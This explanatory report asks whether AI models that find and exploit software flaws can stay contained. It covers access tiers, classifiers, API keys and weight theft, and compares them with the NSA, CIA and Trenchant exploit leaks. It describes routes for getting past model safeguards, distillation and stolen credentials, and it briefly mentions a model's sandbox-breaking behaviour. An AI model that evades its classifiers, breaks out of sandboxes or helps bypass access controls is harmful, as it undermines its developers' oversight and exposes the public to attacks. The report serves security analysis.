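# Can advanced AI cyber capabilities be contained after release? Leaks through suppliers, insiders, third parties and stolen credentials

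## What containing a cyber capability means

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working code to attack them. OpenAI, a rival developer, similarly restricts access to the hacking abilities of its strongest models. Containment here means that only the people a capability's owner chose can use it, and only for uses the owner allowed. The question is who else ends up able to use such a model once a few dozen organisations have access.

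An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not permit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has no fix for yet, and people in security also use the word for an exploit that relies on such a flaw. Zero-days are the most dangerous kind because the defender has no update to install.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI never receive the weights of these models. They send requests to a copy on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Their software usually identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that lets it use the hosted model through an account. An automated filter called a misuse classifier detects and blocks prohibited requests or answers. Restricted release means giving access to a model,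 or to a version with fewer of these safeguards, only to approved organisations or people, who are called its holders.

Most of the published evidence for what the models can do comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Software makers have confirmed some findings of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that Mozilla rated 81 Firefox flaws found with it as high severity. OpenAI also said the model had helped develop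 working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying TechCrunch, puts the cost of that work at $1.2 million. If that second-hand figure is right, each of the 948 flaws cost about $1,300 for someone with access to the model.

### What can escape, and what the owner can take back

Access to the hosted model is the easiest thing to recover. The model stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can cancel a key, suspend an account or shut off the whole service. Such a shutdown occurred when US export controls made Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, unavailable to Anthropic's customers. The company later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But revoking access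 only stops further use, and the user keeps every answer the model has already given. The developer also has to notice an intruder before it can lock them out.

Stolen weights are much worse. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines without a classifier, and the developer has no account to suspend and no record of what the thief asks. The developer may not know about the theft, because copying leaves the original file in place. Nothing the developer does to its own servers affects the copy, which is why the research organisation RAND has a scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates a developer's weight security by how capable an attacker it can withstand.

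The owner of a model also cannot recall the exploits and attack tools that people make with it. An exploit stops working on a machine once the software's maker issues a fix and the user installs it. This protection depends on speed, and the models find flaws faster than people repair them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find as the bottleneck. A holder's list of unpatched findings is therefore dangerous in itself, and a thief who took it would have less need of the model. For many of its own unpatched findings in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets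 the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

Knowledge of how the developer built the model, such as its training methods and choice of data, can also leak. Engineers who change jobs take some of it with them, and nobody can revoke it. Other companies can also work it out for themselves, so secrecy at best delays its spread. Even without this knowledge, outsiders can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This requires only ordinary access to the hosted model, and NDTV reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts at it.

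A capability can leave its holders by several routes:

- An attacker breaks into a supplier of software or services to a holder and takes what that supplier can reach.
- An insider with legitimate access copies the tool, then sells it or publishes it.
- An outsider gets in through the systems of a third party that works with the owner or a holder, as happened with Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026.
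- Someone misconfigures a server, a file store or a test environment and leaves it open.
- A thief gets hold of a credential, such as a password or an API key, and uses the model as though they were the holder.

### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to access tiers

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme it announced on 7 April 2026. The launch partners were mostly large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, but also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Although access was restricted to these participants, they could reach the model through four companies'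 platforms, Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the list, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, names NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA among those added.

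A larger change came with Claude Fable 5, which made a Mythos-class model publicly available behind classifiers that block cyber work with both defensive and offensive uses. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when a Fable 5.2 user asks for an exploit or a penetration test (a simulated attack on a system), the classifiers block the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Containment therefore no longer depends only on limiting who has access, because anyone who got past the classifiers would be using the restricted model without having stolen anything. At the start of June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for such a release,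 and by late August Fable 5 was out.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had reduced safeguards for vetted security teams on Anthropic's less restricted models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the result as three tiers, each with its own checks. The limits below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and were in force at the start of December.

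| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens up | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

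Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, without a new review for the models they already used.

An individual who applies must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need proof that they do this work for a living, such as a testing accreditation or, for an in-house team, staff certifications or a redacted test report. They must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and a login method that resists phishing. Because applicants vouch for these measures themselves, much of the security at their end depends on their word. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

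Some applicants fail for reasons that have little to do with their own conduct. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone diverts the capability or compels an organisation to hand over access. It also calls for extra caution towards firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anthropic tested how much the tiers relax its safeguards by giving Claude Opus 5.5, a model available in all three, ten multistage attack challenges with five attempts at each. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they intervened at some point in 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68 per cent), according to Help Net Security. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026)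 gives practically the same success rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model with no safeguards. Real-time blocks remain under Red Team Access for acts such as deploying ransomware, but the classifiers no longer stop most offensive work. Containment then depends on Anthropic having chosen the right people and on its noticing if it has not.

Anthropic keeps records to detect activity that breaks its policies. By default, Mythos models come with 30 days of data retention, and the programme requires human review of the flags that automated monitoring raises. But organisations that already had an exemption from retention may keep it while Anthropic finishes a system that will store the data and run the monitoring on the customer's side. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees such activity.

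Since October, Anthropic has tightened some of its access rules and loosened others. API keys in Defense Access already expire within seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will stop allowing them there. Its developer console already requires holders in the two higher tiers to turn keys off, which makes a stolen key useless on those accounts. Anthropic has also begun taking applications from firms that want to build the models into defensive products for their customers. Those customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies the restriction on the grounds that someone who can only receive a patch or an alert has far less chance to steer the model towards an attack.

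### OpenAI: Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced trusted access in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for offensive testing. Either the filters around a model or the model's own training to refuse can stop a request to OpenAI's models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), also from OpenAI, shows how much the training matters. On a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 per cent of the time, and 2.0 per cent with Blue access, which removed the outer filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offered only through Red, complied 95 per cent of the time.

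GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as those for proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI first gave the full cyber functions to a small group of testers that included the US government and companies already in the trusted access scheme. It declined to name them to Fortune (2026), so outsiders cannot check who has access.

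According to OpenAI, by the end of November Blue users got relaxed restrictions on Astra only if their organisation also held Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires proof of identity, a legal commitment about use, account security and monitoring. Since September, individual accounts have had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief cannot copy like a password. Approval does not by itself exempt a customer from data retention. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that for GPT-6 Cyber the company added continuous monitoring for model misbehavior and a list of permitted network addresses. A stolen key would then fail from an unlisted address, but an intruder already inside the customer's network would still get through.

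Holders of Daybreak access may not resell it or share it with outsiders. But OpenAI runs a partner programme that lets approved firms use its cyber models in security products and managed services. Daybreak already has "thousands" of participating professionals, according to OpenAI's count, reported in The Vanguard USA.

### The head start

Neither company claims it can keep these abilities scarce for good. Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders "a head start" to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. In June it expected many other AI companies to reach Mythos's level within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release such models without safeguards against misuse. The early end of that range fell in December 2026. OpenAI similarly describes a narrowing window for defenders.

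By this reasoning, containment needs to last only as long as the patching takes. A leak in the first month would do more harm than the same leak a year later, when more of the flaws have fixes and rival models exist. But limiting access to a small group also denies other defenders a head start. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and remove its guardrails.

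Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools available, and each one that gets direct access will be another holder of the capability, with its own staff, suppliers and passwords.

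## The NSA exploits published by the Shadow Brokers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built hacking tools for its own spying, so it had no customers to vet. It kept the tools secret even from the companies whose software they attacked. It still lost a large collection of them, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools from that collection in instalments in 2016 and 2017.

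### The auction, WannaCry and NotPetya

*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) gives both 12 and 13 August 2016 as the date the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The group offered to auction the "cyber weapons" of the Equation Group. The Russian security company Kaspersky had given that name in early 2015 to a very capable team of hackers, which people in the field believed was part of the NSA. The first tools the Shadow Brokers released worked against network equipment from Cisco, Fortinet and others, and those companies issued patches once they saw the tools.

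In January 2017 the group published a list of its folders, which showed that it also held the NSA's tools for attacking Windows. Microsoft cancelled its monthly fixes in February and merged them with the next update. That update, released on 14 March, repaired the first set of flaws the tools relied on. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers posted the tools themselves.

The best known of these exploits is EternalBlue. It uses a flaw in Windows network file sharing, which is often on by default, to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. The attacker can then install DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same release that provides a hidden way to get back into the machine and load other programs.

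WannaCry struck on 12 May, four weeks after the release. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, and its makers spread it with EternalBlue. Reuters' *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries within days. Derek Manky of Fortinet told Reuters that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come of the published tools. In June, another worldwide attack, NotPetya, used some of those tools.

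The usual estimate for WannaCry is about 200,000 infected machines. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries had the NSA's DoublePulsar backdoor before WannaCry began. Check Point, a security company, saw the first large wave of attacks on 21 April, a week after the release, and did not know whether one attacker or several were behind the infections. Adding the two figures would count many machines twice, because WannaCry hit many of the same ones. The larger figure gives a better idea of how fast a published tool spreads, because those infections happened within four weeks of the release. Many people heard about the problem only when WannaCry arrived.

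Estimates of the damage are much rougher. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it at billions of dollars for each of the two attacks, while Itkin and Cohen of Check Point put it at hundreds of millions for WannaCry. Both sources mention these figures only in passing, so the cost of WannaCry is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. Security experts told Reuters that the NSA had alerted Microsoft to the flaw after learning of the theft. The Department of Homeland Security began urging companies to install the update soon after it came out. "This one, we knew it could be a problem," one of its officials said. But Check Point notes that many users were unable to update. Organisations often test an update before they trust it, and some equipment runs software too old to receive one.

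This was close to the best case for a leak. The NSA knew what it had lost, Microsoft released a patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploits, and the government told people to install it. These advantages were lost because people were slow to install the patch and anyone could download a working tool. In June, about three months after the patch came out, NotPetya's makers still found the leaked tools worth using.

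### How the tools got out

No investigation has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers obtained the tools. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) reports that, a month after the first posting, the FBI-led inquiry favoured the theory that an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them. The person reportedly admitted the mistake soon after making it. The investigators had not ruled out that the person left the tools there on purpose, or that several people had made similar mistakes.

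After the mistake, the NSA adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools. It did not warn the makers of the equipment, which let it keep using the tools itself. The sensors detected no foreign spies or criminals using them on American or allied targets, so the agency did not feel obliged to tell the manufacturers. If this account is right, the NSA noticed its loss almost at once and then misjudged it for three years. Such sensors can only detect a tool in use, so they would miss a copy that someone had stored for later.

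The theory also covers only the August 2016 batch. The Windows tools may have leaked another way, and one incident hints that the group knew more than it could have learned from a single stray computer. In April 2017, it responded to a blog post by Jake Williams, a security expert, by naming him as a former member of Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* confirms that he had worked there and had never made it public. An insider could have known this, but so could anyone with files that included names.

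De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, lists another possible origin for the exploits, a break-in at a server the NSA used to launch attacks. Sophos (2017), citing the New York Times, reports that in November 2017, 15 months into the inquiry, the NSA's counterintelligence staff and the FBI still did not know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider's leak or both. It adds that officials feared one or more leakers might still be working at the NSA.

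For a while, Harold Martin looked like the source of the exploits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he worked for at least seven private companies, which placed him as a contractor at several government agencies. From the late 1990s until August 2016, he took home classified material, both paper and digital. Investigators found documents lying open in his home office and in the back seat and trunk of his car. They initially reported at least 50 terabytes of data, but a later estimate was far lower, according to KASU's *Ex-NSA Contractor Who Stole Top Secret Documents Is Sentenced To 9 Years* (2019).

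The timing made Martin an obvious suspect. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019), citing Politico, reports that a Twitter account tied to him sent cryptic messages to two Kaspersky researchers half an hour before the Shadow Brokers first offered the tools. One message read "shelf life, three weeks". Martin also had access to the NSA's hacking unit, and the material in his house included hacking tools. The NSA learned of his theft, which had gone on for nearly 20 years, after the researchers worked out who he was and Kaspersky told the agency. A year later, the US government banned the Russian company's software from its own networks.

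But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Kaspersky tip led to NSA arrest*, written while Martin was negotiating his plea, reports that no public evidence showed he was the group's source. Prosecutors never accused him of passing anything on. He pleaded guilty to keeping the material and was sentenced to nine years in prison in July 2019. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) says officials never found proof that he had shared it with anyone. He had been in jail since August 2016, so somebody else posted the Windows tools in April 2017. His arrest does not show where the group got its files, because it was already offering them for sale before he was arrested.

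Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee, also took secrets home. He was sentenced to 66 months in prison for removing "massive troves" of classified information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. In Martin's case, the department noted that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised and change or abandon programmes as a result. An owner that cannot tell whether anyone else saw its secrets can therefore end up abandoning programmes that were never exposed.

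### Copies made by the targets

At least two other groups were using NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers posted anything. One was Buckeye, an espionage group with links to China. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used a variant of the DoublePulsar backdoor against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own tool, which exploited two Windows flaws that were both zero-days at the time. Two of the NSA exploits in the April 2017 release relied on one of these flaws. The other flaw was Buckeye's own addition, and Microsoft did not fix it until March 2019, after Symantec had reported it.

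Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the NSA's tools. It finds most support for the idea that the group rebuilt them from network traffic it had recorded, perhaps during an NSA attack. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one and worked on newer versions of Windows. The group also never used the NSA's software for managing the tools, so it probably had only a few pieces of the collection. Symantec found less support for the idea that Buckeye got the tools from a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider. People in security had long discussed this kind of reuse in theory, but Symantec called this the first case it had seen, in a release carried by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*.

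Itkin and Cohen found stronger evidence of copying in an exploit called Jian, which gives an attacker who is already on a Windows machine full control of it. Microsoft had attributed Jian to APT31, a Chinese group, but the two researchers showed that it was a copy of an NSA exploit that existed by 2013. Both versions contained the same arbitrary values, including a pair of characters that made no sense to speakers of Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Jian also had code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw that Jian exploits. The NSA's original included that code because it shared a component with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 seems to have copied the component without understanding it.

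The copy dates from 2014, more than two years before the Shadow Brokers released the Windows tools, and APT31 must have had the NSA's actual files, since recorded traffic would not explain the match. Itkin and Cohen offer three ways it could have got them:

- It caught them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target.
- It caught them when the NSA attacked someone else's network that APT31 was also watching.
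- It broke into the NSA's own infrastructure.

The first two require no failure in how the NSA stored its tools. Using an exploit means sending it, or enough of it to rebuild it, to someone else's machine, and a target that is watching can keep what arrives. Background checks and locked-down servers cannot prevent this. The owner can use the tool less often or pick targets that are less likely to notice, but each use carries some risk that the target will capture it.

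These copies were also much harder to notice than a public release. A spy has good reason to keep a copied exploit secret, since publishing it would prompt a patch. The public learned about Buckeye's copy three years after its first known use, and about Jian's origin more than six years after APT31 made it. Lockheed Martin's security team caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft by March 2017, which suggests an attack on an American target, but nobody outside knew then that the exploit was also American. The visible harm was smaller than WannaCry's. Symantec found Buckeye's tool in attacks on a handful of places, including Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, and thinks the likely purpose was to steal information.

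### The dispute over keeping flaws secret

An agency that finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. In the United States, several government agencies weigh these options in a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration created.

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticized governments for "stockpiling" flaws. He compared the NSA's losses, and the leak of CIA tools known as Vault 7, to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The digital rights group EFF had already asked why the NSA had not told Cisco and Fortinet what it knew about the flaws in their products. Ari Schwartz, who had overseen technology security at Obama's National Security Council, told Reuters it was "not sustainable" for governments to think they could keep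 flaws for very long. Other experts put more of the blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who had not patched. James Lewis, a former US official, thought the NSA should be embarrassed but that "hobbling" it would make nobody safer.

The White House answered in November 2017 by publishing the unclassified part of the rules. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former NSA hacker, defended the government's approach in an accompanying statement, which Sauter (2017) reproduces in *Document*. Under the rules, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not yet public. A board weighs the needs of defence, intelligence and police work, business, and relations with other countries. It either discloses the flaw or restricts knowledge of it for a time, and it regularly reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret. Joyce called disclosing everything "tantamount to unilateral disarmament",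 because rival states and criminals would keep collecting flaws. He said he knew of no country that discloses every flaw it finds, and he denied that the government had "massive stockpiles". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes him telling reporters that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" to make systems safer.

Joyce also argued that disclosure was unlikely to fix the flaws that adversaries use, since the government cannot see what they have found. The later findings on Buckeye and Jian count against this. In both cases, attackers used flaws that the NSA had kept secret, and Jian at least was a copy of an NSA exploit. If the agency had reported that flaw in 2013, the copy would not have worked on any machine with the fix, but the flaw stayed unpatched until March 2017. Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and outsiders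 cannot measure the intelligence that the NSA gathered with these tools in the meantime. But they show that an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret has to consider both the risk that a rival will find it independently and the risk that a rival will get it from the agency.

### From exploits to models

The delay between issuing a patch and installing it is the part of this case that applies most directly to AI models, and the problem is larger with them. WannaCry spread around the world in 2017 because enough computers were missing a single update, while the new models find tens of thousands of flaws.

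The risk that targets will copy exploits used against them applies only partly to AI models. If a tester attacks a system with an exploit written by GPT-6 Cyber, the target, or an intruder already watching the target's network, may be able to record the exploit and reuse it until a patch arrives. But recording it would not give them the model or let them generate more exploits with it. The developer can also cut off an intruder's access to the hosted model, whereas the NSA could not disable EternalBlue on other people's computers.

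The biggest difference is how the two lose value. Patches gradually make an exploit useless, even if this takes years. Symantec saw attackers using Buckeye's tool until at least September 2018, 18 months after Microsoft fixed one of the two flaws it exploited. Skilled users can also keep an exploit working for longer. De Tomas Colatin notes that people adapted one of the leaked Cisco exploits to work on newer versions of the software. But somebody had to do that work, and a group that wanted a new zero-day had to find one, as Buckeye did.

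A capable model can do both jobs. When a patch closes one flaw, whoever controls the model can use it to look for another, and the reported cost of OpenAI's Linux kernel exploits suggests that replacements could be cheap. Patching therefore reduces the value of a stolen model much more slowly than that of a stolen exploit. The model loses its value to an attacker only as defenders fix most of the flaws it can find, or as anyone can download an equally good one.

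## Insiders who took exploits from the CIA and Trenchant

Nobody has publicly proved who gave the Shadow Brokers the NSA's tools, but US courts have convicted the people responsible for two other losses of American hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who wanted revenge, sent the agency's tools to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Peter Williams, who ran a defence contractor's hacking unit, sold his employer's tools to a Russian broker because he wanted money. The motive mattered for detection, because WikiLeaks published Schulte's files, while Williams and his buyer both had reason to keep the sale secret.

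### Joshua Schulte and the Vault 7 files

From 2012 to 2016 Schulte wrote software for the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the CIA that spies by hacking. For a time he also administered one of the servers where the developers built their tools. The theft followed a dispute with another developer, according to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The CIA moved Schulte to a different branch in March 2016. In April he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. His managers noticed, warned him and ordered administrator rights moved from the developers to another division.

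The CIA missed an administrator session that Schulte had secretly opened before he lost his administrator rights. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left the office, he used the session to restore those rights, copy the centre's development archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files. By 5 May he had sent the archives to WikiLeaks.

The CIA learned of the theft ten and a half months after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced on 7 March 2017 that it had the files, which it called Vault 7. WikiLeaks had published 26 batches by November. TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump* describes a collection of nearly 9,000 documents and files covering previously undisclosed flaws in Windows, iOS and Android.

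A CIA task force investigated the loss. Its report became public in redacted form after serving as evidence in a court case, when Senator Ron Wyden got a copy from the Justice Department, as the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* recounts. In the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the investigators called everyday security at the centre "woefully lax" and described these gaps:

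- Staff shared the passwords for administrator accounts.
- The centre had not walled off most of its sensitive tools from people who did not need them.
- Nothing effective stopped anyone from copying files to removable drives.
- Old data stayed available indefinitely.
- Nobody monitored what users did on the network, and its servers kept poor audit records.

The network had nevertheless passed certification and met every CIA requirement at the time. The CIA did not require user monitoring on networks of this type.

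Without good records, the CIA could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force admitted that the CIA might still not have known about the theft in October 2017 if the thief had been working for a hostile state and nobody had published the data. It thought thefts of the vast majority of data on the agency's operational systems could go unnoticed in the same way.

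The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the network's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. WikiLeaks had been publishing older versions of tools even though the folder held newer ones that were easier to use. The folder was also better protected than the rest of the collection, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to copy out. Prosecutors later said that Schulte took the centre's entire development archives, but did not specify whether these included the Gold folder.

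The prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, endangered its staff and damaged its ability to spy. They also said WikiLeaks had made the code available to foreign intelligence services, hackers and extortionists, according to Arab News' *40 years in prison for ex-CIA coder who leaked hacking tools* (2024). But in announcing the sentence they named no outside attack that used the code, let alone one like WannaCry. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks had mostly released manuals and only limited source code by October 2017, whereas the Shadow Brokers posted tools that people could run.

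Schulte's lawyers also used the CIA's poor security in his defence, arguing that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same material, as ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reports. At his first trial, in March 2020, the jury convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. Another jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022, more than six years after he copied the files. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covers a separate conviction over child sexual abuse images.

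### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking and surveillance tools. The Justice Department does not name his employer, but news outlets do, including Nextgov in *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). From April 2022 to August 2025 he took at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). The company sold such components only to the US government and selected allies. The Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes all eight as zero-day exploits.

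Williams sold the components to the Russian broker under written contracts, each of which provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for follow-on support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, but he received only $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per component. He admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is about 27 times what he received. A tool's owner cannot count on a high price to keep dangerous buyers from getting it, because an insider who paid nothing to develop it can sell it cheaply.

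Williams's seniority made the theft easier because he could use the access that came with his job, whereas Schulte had to regain access rights that the CIA had revoked. It also gave Williams power over other suspects. SecurityWeek reports that he fired a Trenchant developer who worked on iPhone exploits after blaming him for leaking Chrome browser exploits. If the Chrome exploits were among those Williams had sold, the company suspected a leak but let the person responsible decide whom to blame. Even if they were not, the dismissal would have made it easy for colleagues to think the problem was over.

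The Justice Department has not explained in its announcements how investigators discovered the sales. The FBI interviewed Williams about the theft of trade secrets, and he kept dealing with the broker afterwards. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison. She noted that he had acknowledged harming the intelligence services of the United States and Australia.

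On the same day, the US government sanctioned the broker, a St. Petersburg company called Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to the Treasury's release, which digicat reproduces in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, Operation Zero has traded since 2021 and offers millions of dollars for exploits against widely used software, including American operating systems and encrypted messaging apps. It does not tell the software's makers about the flaws. It advertises that it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries, and Zelenyuk has tried to sell exploits to foreign intelligence agencies.

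The Treasury says that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it does not name. It also sanctioned a former associate of the company, Oleg Kucherov, as a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang that uses its malware to carry out ransomware attacks, including on American hospitals. So the broker had contacts through which a tool could reach criminals, though the Treasury does not claim that Williams's tools reached them this way. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against numerous victims, whom she did not identify.

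The sanctions block any property the targets have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. For the first time, the State Department also used a law that lets it punish foreigners who profit from major thefts of American trade secrets. These measures may make the next purchase harder, but they do not recover the eight components. Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, which the State Department thinks he did partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks.

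An owner that loses an exploit can still destroy most of its value by telling the software's maker about the flaw, but only if the owner knows which exploits are missing and is ready to act. The CIA's task force found that the Center for Cyber Intelligence had built its tools without a plan to limit the damage if they became public.

### The Coruna iPhone exploits

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a kit of iPhone exploits that at least three groups had used within a year. Coruna contains 23 exploits arranged in five chains, each of which takes over an iPhone in several steps after the user visits a malicious web page. Together, the chains work on versions of Apple's iPhone software released from September 2019 to December 2023.

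Google first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against a few chosen targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group put the same exploits on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, but attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had the complete kit and were using it on a very large set of fake websites, mostly about finance, to attack visitors from anywhere. Their version searched phones for bank details and stole from cryptocurrency wallets. SecurityWeek reports that the security company iVerify called this the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

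The kit reached more people as it got older. In February 2025 Google captured an exploit for a browser flaw that Apple had fixed thirteen months earlier, and none of the kit's chains work on the latest version of Apple's software. The criminals were making money from phones whose owners had not updated for almost two years. An exploit is less useful to a spy agency once a patch exists, because an important target may have installed it. Thieves who attack everyone can still use it against people who haven't updated, so an old exploit has resale value. Google suspects there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. It also warns that the groups now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly found flaws.

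Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of the Coruna kit, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The technical evidence fits this but does not identify a company. Google found detailed comments in the code by native English speakers. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told WIRED that the kit resembled other modules publicly attributed to the US government.

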